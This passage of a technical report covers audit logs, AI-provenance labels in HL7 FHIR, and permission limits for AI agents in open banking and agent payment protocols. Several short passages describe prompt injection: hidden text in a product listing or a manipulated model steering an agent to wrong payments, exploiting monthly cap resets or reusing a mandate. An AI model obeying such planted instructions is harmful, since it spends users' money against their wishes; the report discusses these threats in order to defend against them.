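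These measures work inside one hospital, but when a patient's own agent collects records from three clinics, no single organisation has a complete record of what the agent did. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a common structure for such cases. In its example, a user asks her agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. Without linked records, she can't tell which of the three agents was at fault.

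In their design, the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part. The records share a trace number, and each one refers to the event that caused it. The draft has four types of record, which would cover the refill agent like this:

| Record type | Example |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The patient asks for tablets, or Dr. Lee approves the agent |
| Action | The FHIR server accepts a new prescription |
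| Delegation | The refill agent hands the laboratory results to a sub-agent |
| Authorization transition | Dr. Lee withdraws her approval |

By reading records of authorization changes chronologically, an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment, which they can't determine from a list of completed actions.

The design has two optional ways to make records more trustworthy. The first, attestation, attaches evidence about the software that produced a record, such as which program was running and with what settings. In the weakest form, an agent signs its own statement, which proves whose key signed it but not that the statement is true. In the strongest form, a separate verifier checks evidence about the machine.

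The other safeguard is a transparency log. Parties can add records to it, but nobody can remove them. The log returns a receipt for each record. After that, nobody can deny that the record existed or show two auditors different histories.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also want the store of records to be separate from the agent. They write that an agent that records itself "cannot, by itself, deliver non-repudiation to a third party", where non-repudiation means proof that nobody can later disown. They allow each agent to run its own store as a simpler alternative, though this requires more trust in whoever operates it.

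Their architecture cannot help if a service will not record what happened, or if all the parties collude. It can only reconstruct events afterwards, not stop them. It is also at an early stage, with placeholder field names and examples that are not yet consistent. The text puts the user in a token's `sub` field, but the sample token has the agent there, so a server that followed IHE's mapping would log the agent as the user.

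The proposal has no working group behind it. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session to form one, with Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft as fellow proponents (Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*). The IETF's record lists the request as declined on July 6. Lack of interest in agents was not the reason, since three of the five such sessions at the July meeting were about them (IETF, 2026). Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of the draft on September 7, but it remains a proposal by two individuals. A hospital can borrow its ideas, especially the shared trace number, but should not expect to buy products that conform to it.

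### How much to store, and for how long

The refill agent makes 7,800 calls a day, each of which produces an entry on the FHIR server. At an assumed 2.5 KB per entry, the log grows by 19.5 MB a day, or about 7 GB a year. If the client also logs every call, the total doubles to about 14 GB a year. The New York pilot averaged nearly 12,000 records a day, so the number of entries is not unusual for a health system.

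Prompts take far more space because an agent typically sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far at every step. If each renewal takes 14 model calls with 40 KB of text each, the application's record grows by 336 MB a day, or about 123 GB a year. Storing repeated text only once would cut this growth sharply. Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog could produce gigabytes to terabytes of data a day across a hospital.

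They suggest keeping everything during a pilot and after each major update, then keeping only samples or risky cases, with summaries for the long term. For an agent that writes prescriptions, sampling would save too little storage to be worth it, since 123 GB fits on an ordinary laptop. The disputed renewal may also well be one that nobody flagged. Privacy is a better reason than storage to delete prompts.

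### The privacy of the log

A log can reveal sensitive information even if it contains no clinical notes. When the server refuses to show the refill agent a diagnosis of opioid dependence, the log entry can include the record's `ETH` label, which discloses what the patient wanted to withhold. Search terms can also reveal a diagnosis. HL7 expects hospitals to limit access to the log to security, privacy and records staff, who can prepare reports for everyone else. AI agents that do clinical work should not have access to the log.

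Prompts are even more sensitive, since they may contain much of a patient's chart. If the application sends its log to an outside monitoring service, that service also receives the chart. MedLog can store a pointer to a patient record instead of a copy. The pointer should include the version number, because otherwise it will lead to the current version of the record, which may have changed since the log entry was made.

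Kühlewind and Birkholz propose submitting only a hash of the conversation to logs that several organisations share, and keeping the text elsewhere. If the text is short or predictable, an outsider can hash likely sentences and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this. Services that receive the same trace number can also combine what they know about a patient, so the draft suggests giving each service a different number where they don't need to compare records.

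### What the law requires

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the U.S. health privacy law, requires hospitals to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain electronic health information. This includes the refill agent's requests, because they go through the hospital's record system. The rule does not prescribe AuditEvent or any other format, and it sets no retention period specifically for logs. It does require hospitals to keep certain compliance documents for six years, so six years is a common choice for logs too. Six years of the refill agent's entries on the FHIR server would take up about 43 GB.

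HIPAA also lets patients request a list of certain disclosures of their data. IHE has an audit pattern for these disclosures, but notes that only a few kinds of export qualify under US rules. A patient could not use this right to find out whether the hospital's own agent had read her chart.

ONC's certification program has gone further than HIPAA on tamper resistance. Under its audit criteria, a product must have logging on by default, be unable to change or delete log entries, and be able to detect alterations. ONC proposed in December 2025 to drop more than half of its certification criteria, though the final rule dropped fewer. The HIPAA duty applies regardless of certification, but before relying on a product's certificate, a hospital should check whether the audit criteria are still in the program and whether the vendor certified against them.

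The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, requires every health record system it covers to include a logging component that records who accessed the data, which categories they accessed, when, and where the data came from. The requirement applies from March 2029 to systems that handle prescriptions and patient summaries, and from March 2031 to those that handle laboratory results. Patients will be able to see who accessed their data for at least three years after each access. But the regulation refers to healthcare providers and individuals, so a system might comply by recording a doctor's name without recording that the doctor used an agent.

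Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and users can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Organisations that use such a system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date would probably apply to the refill agent if its judgements about drugs made it a medical device that needs outside assessment. An agent that only passed requests to a pharmacist might not be high-risk.

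Article 12 does not prescribe a format either. HL7 Austria's *EUAITransparencyIG*, a proof of concept with synthetic data, shows how an AuditEvent could meet the article's logging requirement. Its example records one run of an AI system, links that run to a description of the model and includes a digital signature that lets an auditor detect later changes to the entry.

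## Marking health records that AI wrote or changed

Suppose the patient who takes blood pressure tablets moves away, and the hospital sends a copy of her chart to her new clinic. The chart includes prescription 9041, which the refill agent wrote on Dr. Lee's authority. The AuditEvent that identifies the agent stays in the hospital's log, so the clinic sees only a prescription from Dr. Lee. If the clinic copies it into its own system, or a researcher adds it to a data set, later readers can't tell that software decided to renew it.

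A mark on the prescription itself can be included in every copy. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide for FHIR Release 4, defines one required mark and two optional additions.

| Mark | Required | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the whole record | Yes | AI produced or changed at least part of it |
| Label on one element | No | Which part |
| Provenance record | No | Which AI system, what it received, who reviewed the result |

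### The AIAST label

The required label is the code `AIAST`, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". It goes in `meta.security`, the field that also holds sensitivity labels. Without the address of the code list, it looks like this on the prescription:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "id": "9041",
  "meta": {
    "security": [{
      "code": "AIAST",
      "display": "Artificial Intelligence asserted"
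    }]
  }
}
```

Software can check this field on any record without a second request.

The AI label shares a field with sensitivity labels, so if the enforcement point overwrites the whole field when it replaces codes such as `ETH` with a general confidentiality level, it also erases `AIAST`. The hospital should check a few outgoing records for this. The label can also get lost when software converts a record to HL7's older formats, CDA and version 2, which the guide does not yet cover.

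The guide has no method for detecting AI use, so the system that produces a record has to declare it. If a doctor pastes a paragraph from a chatbot into a note, the note has no label unless she or her software adds one. For the refill agent, the hospital can have the FHIR server label everything created with the agent's token, but only if the agent has its own identity. The label then doesn't depend on the model or the connector.

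### Labelling part of a record

In one of HL7's examples, only the conclusion of a laboratory report, that the patient has a bloodstream infection with *Staphylococcus aureus*, comes from AI. The conclusion and its code each have an `AIAST` label. The report as a whole also has `AIAST`, plus a second code meaning that software should look for labels inside. A program that must not rely on AI's interpretations can drop the conclusion and still use the measurements.

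### The Provenance record

The label does not identify the AI system. For that, the guide uses Provenance, a separate resource that describes how a record came to be. A simplified one for prescription 9041 could look like this:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [{ "reference": "MedicationRequest/9041" }],
  "recorded": "2026-12-01T09:00:41Z",
  "reason": [{ "text": "AIAST" }],
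  "agent": [{
    "type": { "text": "author" },
    "who": { "reference": "Device/refill-agent-v7" },
    "onBehalfOf": { "reference": "Practitioner/dr-lee" }
  }],
  "entity": [
    { "role": "derivation",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/refill-prompt-v3" } },
    { "role": "derivation",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/model-card-12" } },
    { "role": "source",
      "what": { "reference": "Observation/5512" } }
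  ]
}
```

The `target` is the record that the AI wrote. As in an AuditEvent, `agent` means any participant. Here the participant is the AI system, recorded as a Device with its manufacturer and version. If a pharmacist had reviewed the prescription, she would be a second participant with the role of verifier.

The `entity` list holds what went into the prescription, which in this example is the prompt, a kidney test result and a model card. A model card describes a model, including who produced it and what data they trained it on. HL7 supports two model card formats, one from the AI company Hugging Face and one from the Coalition for Health AI, without preferring either. A hospital may have to demand the card in its contract, because the US rule that cut ONC's certification criteria in October also stopped requiring certified software to show users such facts about its predictive tools,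 according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

The link between the prescription and its Provenance is stored only in the Provenance, so someone who has only the prescription cannot tell that a Provenance exists. Moehrke, a co-author of the guide, suggests three remedies in *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025). Readers can treat the label as a cue to search for Provenance, the creator can embed the Provenance in the record, or a program can add `_revinclude` to its search so that the server returns both. When the hospital sends a chart to another clinic, it should include the Provenance records, because the clinic may not have access to the hospital's server.

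Provenance records, like the logs, can expose private information. The list of inputs, for example, may point to a record that the patient asked the hospital to withhold. The hospital should therefore apply her consent choices to the Provenance as well as to the prescription.

### From a choice to a requirement

HL7 did not always require the label. In the version that went to ballot in January 2026, it let implementers choose between the label and Provenance according to their needs. A later draft strongly recommended using both but left the label optional because labels "may have adverse effects" in some unspecified uses.

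When the label is optional, a reader who finds none has to search for Provenance on every record. Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026) reports that Moehrke made this argument at a developers' meeting on August 6 and said that almost all responses on HL7's discussion forum favoured requiring the label. The change log for version 1.0.0 lists the label as mandatory. Provenance is still optional, and HL7 forbids software to conclude from a missing Provenance that AI was not involved.

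The change also fixed a problem in the ballot version, which allowed a record to have labels on its AI-written parts but no `AIAST` at the top. Software that checked only the top would have missed those labels.

HL7 does not appear to have formally published the first edition yet. The build of version 1.0.0, which dates from October 28 or later, is still marked "not an authorized publication", and its front page has a placeholder for the plain-language summary. A publication request in HL7's *Validation Results for AITransparency* lists the current published version as "n/a". A hospital can start using the label now because the `AIAST` code is already part of HL7's general terminology, but details of the Provenance profile could still change.

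### Recalling the output of a faulty prompt

On December 3, a pharmacist finds that version 3 of the refill agent's prompt tells it to accept kidney tests up to 24 months old, although the hospital's limit is 12 months. The agent has written 6,000 prescriptions with this version since November 24. The renewal rule didn't catch the problem because the drugs and doses were unchanged.

If the hospital recorded Provenance for every prescription, one search finds them all:

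```
GET /Provenance?entity=DocumentReference/refill-prompt-v3
```

The server returns the Provenance records that list this prompt, and each record's `target` points to a prescription. If the fault were in the AI system instead, the search would be `GET /Provenance?agent=Device/refill-agent-v7`.

HL7 cautions that the records found by such a search may need review but are not necessarily wrong. Most of these patients probably had a recent kidney test. At five minutes each, reviewing all 6,000 prescriptions would take 500 hours. But each Provenance also lists the test that the agent received, so software can pick out the renewals that relied on a test more than 12 months old. If those are 5% of the total, a pharmacist has 300 to review, which takes 25 hours.

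Now suppose the hospital began recording Provenance only on November 28. The same search returns 3,600 prescriptions and misses the 2,400 from the first four days, and nothing in the reply shows that any are missing. Those prescriptions still have the label, so the hospital can search for it by date:

```
GET /MedicationRequest?_security=AIAST
    &authoredon=ge2026-11-24&authoredon=lt2026-11-28
```

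This also returns prescriptions from every other AI system in the hospital. Staff can separate them with the server's AuditEvents, which identify the agent, and the application's own record, which has the prompt. A clinic that received copies has neither. (A hospital that blocks searches by label to protect sensitive records would need an exception here for the staff who run recalls.)

A recall can fail even with complete Provenance if the prompt is stored badly. The guide lets a creator copy the prompt's text into each Provenance, where a search by reference can't find it. Editing a prompt in place is just as bad, because the faulty and corrected versions then share one address. The hospital should save each version once, as a separate document, and never change it. HL7 similarly suggests creating a new Device for each new configuration of the AI system. This helps in a recall but is inconvenient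 for consents that name a particular Device.

In one of HL7's examples, the log shows everything the AI searched, while Provenance lists only the inputs the AI judged relevant and used. A language model's account of what it used may be wrong, so the connector should list every record it passed to the model. Otherwise, a recall of a faulty laboratory result may miss some of the prescriptions that depended on it.

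Like the server's log, Provenance can't reveal wrongful refusals, because a refusal creates no record to mark. If version 3 had required a kidney test from the past month, the hospital would have to find the affected patients through the application's record. Later decisions are also hard to trace. If a doctor read prescription 9041 and changed a different drug because of it, there is usually no link to follow. If another AI system used the prescription to write a summary, though, a search for Provenance with that prescription as an input can find the summary.

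### Two practices in Germany

The guide is already in use in outpatient care in Germany. Malte Sussdorff, an engineer at the company cognovis, told the August meeting that his implementation was running in two practices with about ten doctors. It works in five steps:

1. Software turns the doctor's speech into text.
2. Another program replaces identifying details, so that the language model does not receive them.
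3. The language model extracts suggested FHIR records from the text.
4. The doctor approves the suggestions.
5. The system saves the approved records with Provenance.

Sussdorff had used only Provenance until then, and opened a ticket during the meeting to add the label. In the design he is building, each field that AI wrote or changed has a small "AI assisted" tag beside it, which doctors can click to see the Provenance. The screen checks the label to determine whether to show the tag, so it does not have to search for Provenance for every field. He estimated that the work would take about an hour of planning with an AI agent and a day of implementation.

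This suggests that cost is not much of an obstacle, at least for a small company that controls its own product. But it is one developer's account, and it does not show whether the doctors use the tags or catch more errors because of them.

### Chains of AI systems

The German system is a chain of two AI systems, one that transcribes the speech and another that interprets the text. Gino Canessa of Microsoft pointed out at the meeting that a voice agent that fills in a form would need separate Provenance records for transcribing, extracting and filling in. Moehrke acknowledged that the guide does not address such chains and agreed to add a note saying so. An earlier draft mentioned agents that call tools or other agents and suggested attaching a workflow diagram to the Provenance, but the current text omits this.

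Sussdorff's team handles the chain by hand. It saves the transcript as a separate record, labeled as dictation and with its own Provenance, before passing it to the next step. A hospital could do the same with the refill agent's sub-agents by saving the laboratory sub-agent's summary before the refill agent reads it. This approach requires storing more data about each patient.

Gaps in Provenance compound over a chain of steps. If each of three steps records Provenance 90% of the time, and the omissions are independent, an investigator can trace only about 73% (0.9³) of the final records back to the start.

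### When most records have the label

HL7 states that `AIAST` does not show how much AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result. In 2025, Moehrke described three degrees of influence: data that AI wrote, data that AI recommended and a person approved, and data that a person wrote with AI's help. The project's ballot version included experimental codes for this kind of context, but HL7 later removed them. A prescription that the refill agent wrote alone now has the same label as a note in which AI suggested one phrase. Provenance can add the reviewer's name, but it does not distinguish a pharmacist who approved a prescription after three seconds from one who spent five minutes on it.

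The guide also defines AI broadly, as any computer-based logic that might affect later users' confidence in the data. Suppose the hospital's doctors write 1,400 prescriptions a day on top of the refill agent's 600. If only the agent's prescriptions are labeled, the label marks 30% of the total. If the doctors then start using software that drafts most of theirs, the label might cover 1,900 of the 2,000. A pharmacist who sees it on 95% of prescriptions will soon stop noticing it.

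HL7 expects some programs to exclude AI-influenced data, including those used for model training and medication decision support. Excluding it from training makes sense, because a model trained mostly on AI output can degrade. But a program that checks for drug interactions must not ignore prescriptions just because AI wrote them, since the patient is probably taking the medication. It could reasonably exclude an AI-written diagnosis.

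A warning would be more useful to staff if it appeared only on AI-written records that no person has reviewed. The label alone can't support this, so a hospital that wants such a warning has to make Provenance compulsory for its agents. The connector would need a separate credential that only allows it to create Provenance, and it would make 600 more writes a day. The extra writes seem well worth it because the recall also depends on the Provenance records.

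### AGENT-O: describing the agent itself

Provenance identifies the refill agent, and the model card describes the model inside it. Neither has a standard place for what the agent as a whole may do, such as which tools it can use and when a person must step in. Li and Tao (2026), at the Mayo Clinic, propose an "Agent Card" for this in *AGENT-O*. They built an ontology, a formal vocabulary that software can query, with 252 classes for things such as tools, human review and fallback plans. It distinguishes between a model's role in the agent, its version and the particular copy that ran. That would help in a recall where the model was sound but one installation had the wrong settings.

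Li and Tao also used GPT-5.1 to score how completely 279 papers on health care agents reported their systems. Where the category applied, 84.6% of the papers described the agent's architecture incompletely or not at all. The figure was 82.8% for governance and safety, and 25.8% for evaluation. These percentages are rough because the papers came from two existing reviews and Li and Tao did not have several people check the scores. They also cover only what researchers published, so they don't show how much hospitals know about the agents they run.

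The researchers see HL7's guide as complementary to their own work. An Agent Card does not certify that an agent is good or ready for use, and the proposal dates only from August 2026. A hospital could still use the idea by keeping a dated description of the refill agent's tools, scopes and review rules, and linking each version to the matching Device.

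## Bank account access and payments: permissions tied to an amount and a payee

Some bank formats put the amount and the payee in the permission itself, because a permission to "make payments" with no amount attached would let a program empty an account. A FHIR scope can't limit a dose or quantity, so a hospital has to do that with a separate server rule.

### How a customer gives software access to her account

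In open banking, banks let outside software read accounts or start payments through a structured interface, with the customer's approval. Suppose Ms. Shah, who banks in London, wants an AI agent to watch her balance and pay her household bills. The agent has to connect to the bank through a firm that the UK's financial regulator has approved, and the bank sees that firm as the caller, whichever agent or model the firm's app runs.

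Access to her account data takes four steps:

1. The app registers a consent with the bank. The consent lists the kinds of data the app wants, such as balances and transactions, and can include an expiry date and a limit on how old the transactions may be.
2. The app sends Ms. Shah to her bank, where she logs in, chooses the accounts and approves.
3. The bank issues the app a token linked to that consent.
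4. The bank checks every later request against the consent.

A consent may have no expiry date, so UK rules added a regular check. At first, customers had to log in again every 90 days. OBIE, which then ran the UK standard, allowed banks to delegate this check to the app. In 2022 the regulator replaced the login with a simpler check, requiring apps to ask customers every 90 days whether they still agree. An agent that can press buttons in the app could answer for Ms. Shah, so the firm should send the question to her phone.

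She can withdraw her consent in the app or at her bank, which lists the apps she has connected. Withdrawing it at the bank is safer if she no longer trusts the app.

In the United States, the main standard comes from Financial Data Exchange (FDX), a non-profit whose members include banks and the companies that collect data from them. An FDX consent lists the accounts and the groups of data an app may read, such as transactions or statements. It can cover a single use, last a set number of days, or continue until the customer withdraws it. A 2024 federal rule required apps to ask again at least once a year, but banks immediately challenged it in court. FDX deals mainly with reading data, so the UK is the better example for payments.

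### A request for one payment to one payee

OAuth has a standard way to write a permission that is too specific for a scope. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), define a field for this called `authorization_details`. If Ms. Shah's agent wants to pay her energy bill, the field could contain this:

```json
[{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
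  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "locations": ["https://bank.example/payments"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "GBP", "amount": "84.20" },
  "creditorName": "Northside Energy",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "GB33BUKB20201555555555" },
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "November bill"
}]
```

The bank's authorization server shows Ms. Shah these details and asks for her approval. It then passes them to the payment server, usually inside the token. If the agent tries to send £842.00 or pay a different account, the payment doesn't match the token and the bank refuses it.

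| | FHIR scope `patient/MedicationRequest.c` | Payment request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Create prescriptions | Start a payment |
| Quantity | Any drug at any dose | £84.20 |
| For whom | One patient, whom the server sets separately | Northside Energy's account |
| How often | Until the token expires | Once, if the bank enforces that |

For the last row, no field in the request limits the agent to one payment, so the bank has to mark the approval as used after the first. Otherwise the agent could pay the same bill again until the token expired.

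An authorization server must also refuse a request that contains a type or field it doesn't recognise. If the agent's software adds a limit that the bank hasn't implemented, the request fails. A server without this rule might ignore the limit and let the payment through.

Permissions this precise require someone to define each type in advance. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave the meaning of the fields to each interface, and there is no general method for deciding whether one request covers more than another. A hospital or bank that wants permissions to narrow as one agent delegates to another would have to write its own comparison for each type. The IETF's February 2026 draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, would let servers publish the format of each type and reply to a failed request with the required details, ready to copy into a new one. This would help an agent that connects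 to an unfamiliar bank, as long as the customer still has to approve the new request.

UK banks achieve much the same result without this field. The app first registers a payment consent that contains the amount and payee, and Ms. Shah approves it at her bank. The payment the app then submits has to match that consent.

### FAPI 2.0: protecting the token and the request

These limits work only if nobody alters the request on its way to the bank or uses a stolen token. FAPI 2.0 is a stricter version of OAuth for cases where such attacks would do serious harm. *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile* (Fett, Tonge and Heenan, 2025) requires every access token to be bound to the program that received it. The program must prove that it holds the matching private key, either through the certificate on its connection or through a signed proof with each request. A thief who finds the token in a log file can't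 use it without that key.

FAPI also changes how the request reaches the bank. In ordinary OAuth, the details can pass through the customer's browser, where someone could change £84.20 to £842.00. Under FAPI, the app sends the details directly to the authorization server, which returns a reference that expires in less than ten minutes. The app then sends only that reference through the browser.

Researchers have formally proved that FAPI's design resists a defined set of attacks. At publication, the detailed proofs covered only flows in which a user approves the request, in the browser or on a separate device. They did not cover programs that obtain tokens without a user, as SMART Backend Services does. A hospital that adopted FAPI for its unattended agents would get the bound tokens, but the full security proof would not apply to those agents.

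FAPI can't protect against a manipulated model either. If a hidden instruction causes Ms. Shah's agent to request the wrong payment, the app still sends that request with the correct key.

The profile has been final since February 2025, and the OpenID Foundation's *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile and FAPI 2.0 Message Signing* (2025) announced tests that let vendors certify their products. Not all banks use it yet. Danske Bank, for example, describes a login flow for its UK payments interface that FAPI 2.0 no longer permits.

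### The European rule on amount and payee

For online payments, European law also requires the customer's approval to be tied to a specific amount and payee, which is called dynamic linking. The EU's rules on strong customer authentication, which the UK kept after Brexit, require the customer to prove her identity in two independent ways, such as a fingerprint and a registered phone. The bank has to show her the amount and the payee, and her approval produces a code that works only for that combination.

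An agent can still save her effort under this rule. For a batch of payments, one approval can cover the total and the list of payees, so the agent could prepare ten bills for her to approve together. Banks may also skip the check for some payments, including small ones, repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and payments to payees the customer has listed as trusted.

The rule works less well for an agent that shops on its own. Suppose Ms. Shah tells her agent on Monday to buy a blood pressure monitor for at most £60, and the agent finds one for £54 on Thursday. On Monday she approved a maximum price but not an exact amount, and perhaps not a specific shop. Unless an exemption applies, the bank would have to ask her to approve the payment on Thursday.

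### Variable recurring payments

The UK's variable recurring payment (VRP) format lets a customer approve limits once, after which an app can make multiple payments within them. Open Banking UK's *Domestic VRP consents* calls these limits control parameters. UK regulators first required the largest banks to offer VRPs for "sweeping" (moving money between a customer's own accounts), but the format also allows payments to businesses.

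For her energy bills, Ms. Shah could approve these limits, shown here in simplified form:

```json
"ControlParameters": {
  "ValidFromDateTime": "2026-12-01T00:00:00Z",
  "ValidToDateTime": "2027-11-30T23:59:59Z",
  "MaximumIndividualAmount": { "Amount": "120.00", "Currency": "GBP" },
  "PeriodicLimits": [{
    "PeriodType": "Month",
    "PeriodAlignment": "Calendar",
    "Amount": "200.00",
    "Currency": "GBP"
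  }]
}
```

The bank keeps a running total and checks each payment against both caps.

| Date | Payment | Month's total if paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 4 | £130.00 | £130.00 | Refused, over £120 |
| December 5 | £84.20 | £84.20 | Paid |
| December 20 | £118.00 | £202.20 | Refused, over £200 for the month |
| January 2 | £118.00 | £118.00 | Paid |

According to Danske Bank, the app can renew its access tokens repeatedly and needs no new approval while the consent is valid and the payments stay within its limits. The bank can rely on an exemption to comply with the rule on strong authentication. OBIE describes an alternative in which the bank delegates the check to the payment firm, which then asks the customer to approve each amount and payee.

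Under the caps, Ms. Shah can lose at most £2,400 over the 12 months. But the monthly cap resets on the first of each month, so a manipulated agent could spend £200 on December 31 and another £200 on January 1. A £200 limit on spending over any 30 consecutive days would prevent this.

The caps may protect her less if a consent doesn't specify the payee's account, or if she gives one app several consents for the same payee. Open Banking UK's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs* covers both cases. In the first, the agent could send up to £200 a month to anyone. In the second, two consents with a £200 cap allow £400 if the bank counts each one separately.

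Open Banking UK's *Domestic VRP consents* requires the bank to reject any change to the sums, dates or control parameters when an app moves an old consent to version 4.0 of the UK standard, so the app can't use the move to raise a cap.

### Protocols for AI shoppers

A VRP suits payments to a known supplier, but an agent that shops around doesn't know in advance which shop it will pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is for this kind of purchase. The customer signs a mandate, a digital document that records what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. More than 60 firms supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

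The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two modes. If the customer is present, she sees the final basket and signs for exactly that, which resembles an ordinary online purchase. If she is absent, the agent buys within limits she signed earlier. For the blood pressure monitor, the second mode would work like this:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The Checkout Mandate describes what it may buy, and the Payment Mandate sets a maximum of £60.
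2. A trusted screen, which must not depend on a language model, shows Ms. Shah both mandates, and she signs them. They include the agent's public key, so no other program can use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent finds a monitor for £54, and the shop sends it a signed copy of the basket.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this purchase. Both contain a hash of the shop's basket, so they don't work for a different one.
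5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the provider of the payment credential, which could be her bank or a digital wallet. The provider compares the purchase with her limits and releases a credential for it.
6. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate, and its payment processor charges the card.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

AP2 treats the agent as "a potential attacker", so all the checks have to run in ordinary code, even if a shop uses a language model to talk to customers.

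| Party | What it checks | What it can produce in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Signatures, basket hash, limits on what the agent may buy | Checkout Mandate and receipt |
| Credential provider | Signatures, spending limits | Payment Mandate and receipt |
| Payment processor | Whether the credential is for this basket | Payment Mandate and receipt |
| Agent's software | | All four documents |

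Besides a price limit, an open Payment Mandate can set a total budget, permitted payees, a range of dates and a maximum number of purchases, according to Eco, a payments company. Each party sees only the limits it needs to check. The shop needn't learn that Ms. Shah was willing to pay £60, and might raise the price if it did.

If Ms. Shah disputes the purchase, an investigator can recalculate the hashes to confirm that the mandates and receipts belong together. These documents show what she approved, what the shop offered and what the processor charged. But her bank may hold only the payment documents, and would have to get the Checkout Mandate from the shop or the agent's software. The specification doesn't yet provide an automatic way to do this, and it leaves retention periods and dispute handling to others. Like a FHIR AuditEvent, the documents also don't record why the agent chose this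 monitor over another.

The card networks have their own schemes. Mastercard wants agents to pay with tokenised versions of the customer's chosen card, as PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports. Tokenisation replaces the card number with a substitute, so the agent never holds the real one. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has the agent sign its requests to a shop's website, which helps the shop distinguish approved agents from other automated traffic.

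Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, which works with AP2. It combines the customer's verified identity, her instructions and the resulting transaction in one signed record. A card issuer can also benefit from knowing when software made a purchase. PayPal, which uses names from an earlier version of AP2, describes a Payment Mandate that lets the issuer see that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

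### How far adoption has got

The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, took over AP2 and Verifiable Intent in April. Its payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is turning them into common specifications. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, has published its own draft framework. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer authorised, information they don't routinely exchange today.

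Shops will probably have to support several protocols for a while. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working to make theirs compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

Actual use is still low. Hobart-Williams (2026) reports in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in live use in late October and expected to double that number within months. Visa's chief executive called the volume "very small", and the company did not disclose how many of its 281 billion transactions in the year came from agents. In July, Mastercard cited an estimate that agents were involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value, which would make the average agent purchase about half the size of an ordinary one. The estimate doesn't show how many of those purchases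 used signed mandates. The dispute evidence in particular has had little testing at scale.

### What a valid approval can miss

The amount and the payee protect Ms. Shah only if she reads them. FAPI recommends that banks give users the information they need for an informed decision, and AP2 requires the trusted screen to obtain informed consent, but she can still approve a payment without reading the details. An agent could make this more likely by asking more often. At five purchases a week, she would get 260 requests a year and might soon approve them by habit. VRPs and open mandates reduce the number of requests, but each approval then covers more money. For small household purchases, I expect a few approvals with low caps to work better than a request for every item.

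Even a careful reader can approve the wrong payment. Suppose a thief sends the agent a fake energy bill with his own account number. Ms. Shah sees "Northside Energy, £84.20", as she expected, and has no reason to know the account number. The request reaches the bank unaltered, so checking its signature would not reveal the fraud. Many European banks now compare the payee's name with the name on the account before a transfer, which would probably catch it.

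A bad purchase can also comply with a mandate. The £54 monitor might be inaccurate, or text hidden in a product listing might have steered the agent towards it. The purchase still complies because the item is a blood pressure monitor, it costs less than £60, and every signature is genuine. The evidence may count against Ms. Shah, because the shop can prove that she authorised the agent to buy such a product. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits, so a mandate could require a monitor from an approved list. But somebody would have to maintain the list, and Ms. Shah would have to think to ask for it.

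An AP2 agent must not present an open mandate again unless the first attempt failed, since it could otherwise buy two monitors with one approval. AP2 also relies on the agent to follow this rule, which an agent under an attacker's control could ignore. The credential provider can better enforce the rule because it sees each request for a payment credential, so it should count those requests itself.

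### What health care could borrow

The clearest candidate is a numeric limit inside the permission. A hospital could define its own `authorization_details` type for the refill agent:

```json
[{
  "type": "medication_renewal",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "patient": "Patient/12345",
  "drug": "blood-pressure-tablet-5mg",
  "max_tablets": 28,
  "max_tablets_per_day": 1,
  "max_renewals_in_28_days": 1
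}]
```

This type is invented, but the standard already has medical examples. In one, Lodderstedt and colleagues show a request to read records with particular sensitivity codes, including `ETH` for substance use. Another, based on Norway's health system, gives the requester's profession and the reason for the request, which a FHIR scope has no fields for.

With such a permission, Dr. Lee would see the same limits that the server enforces. Another hospital could also enforce them if it supported the same permission type, whereas a rule on the first hospital's server applies only there. To enforce the limit on renewals, the server has to keep a running total, as with a VRP, because a new token doesn't record earlier renewals.

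The hospital should keep its renewal rule, which compares each new prescription with the current one. If Dr. Lee lowers the dose after the authorization server issues a token, the token still contains the old maximum, but the rule uses the new dose.

Health care could adopt FAPI's bound tokens more easily, since Fett and colleagues name e-health as a suitable use. AP2's requirement for an approval screen that doesn't depend on a language model would also suit prescriptions.

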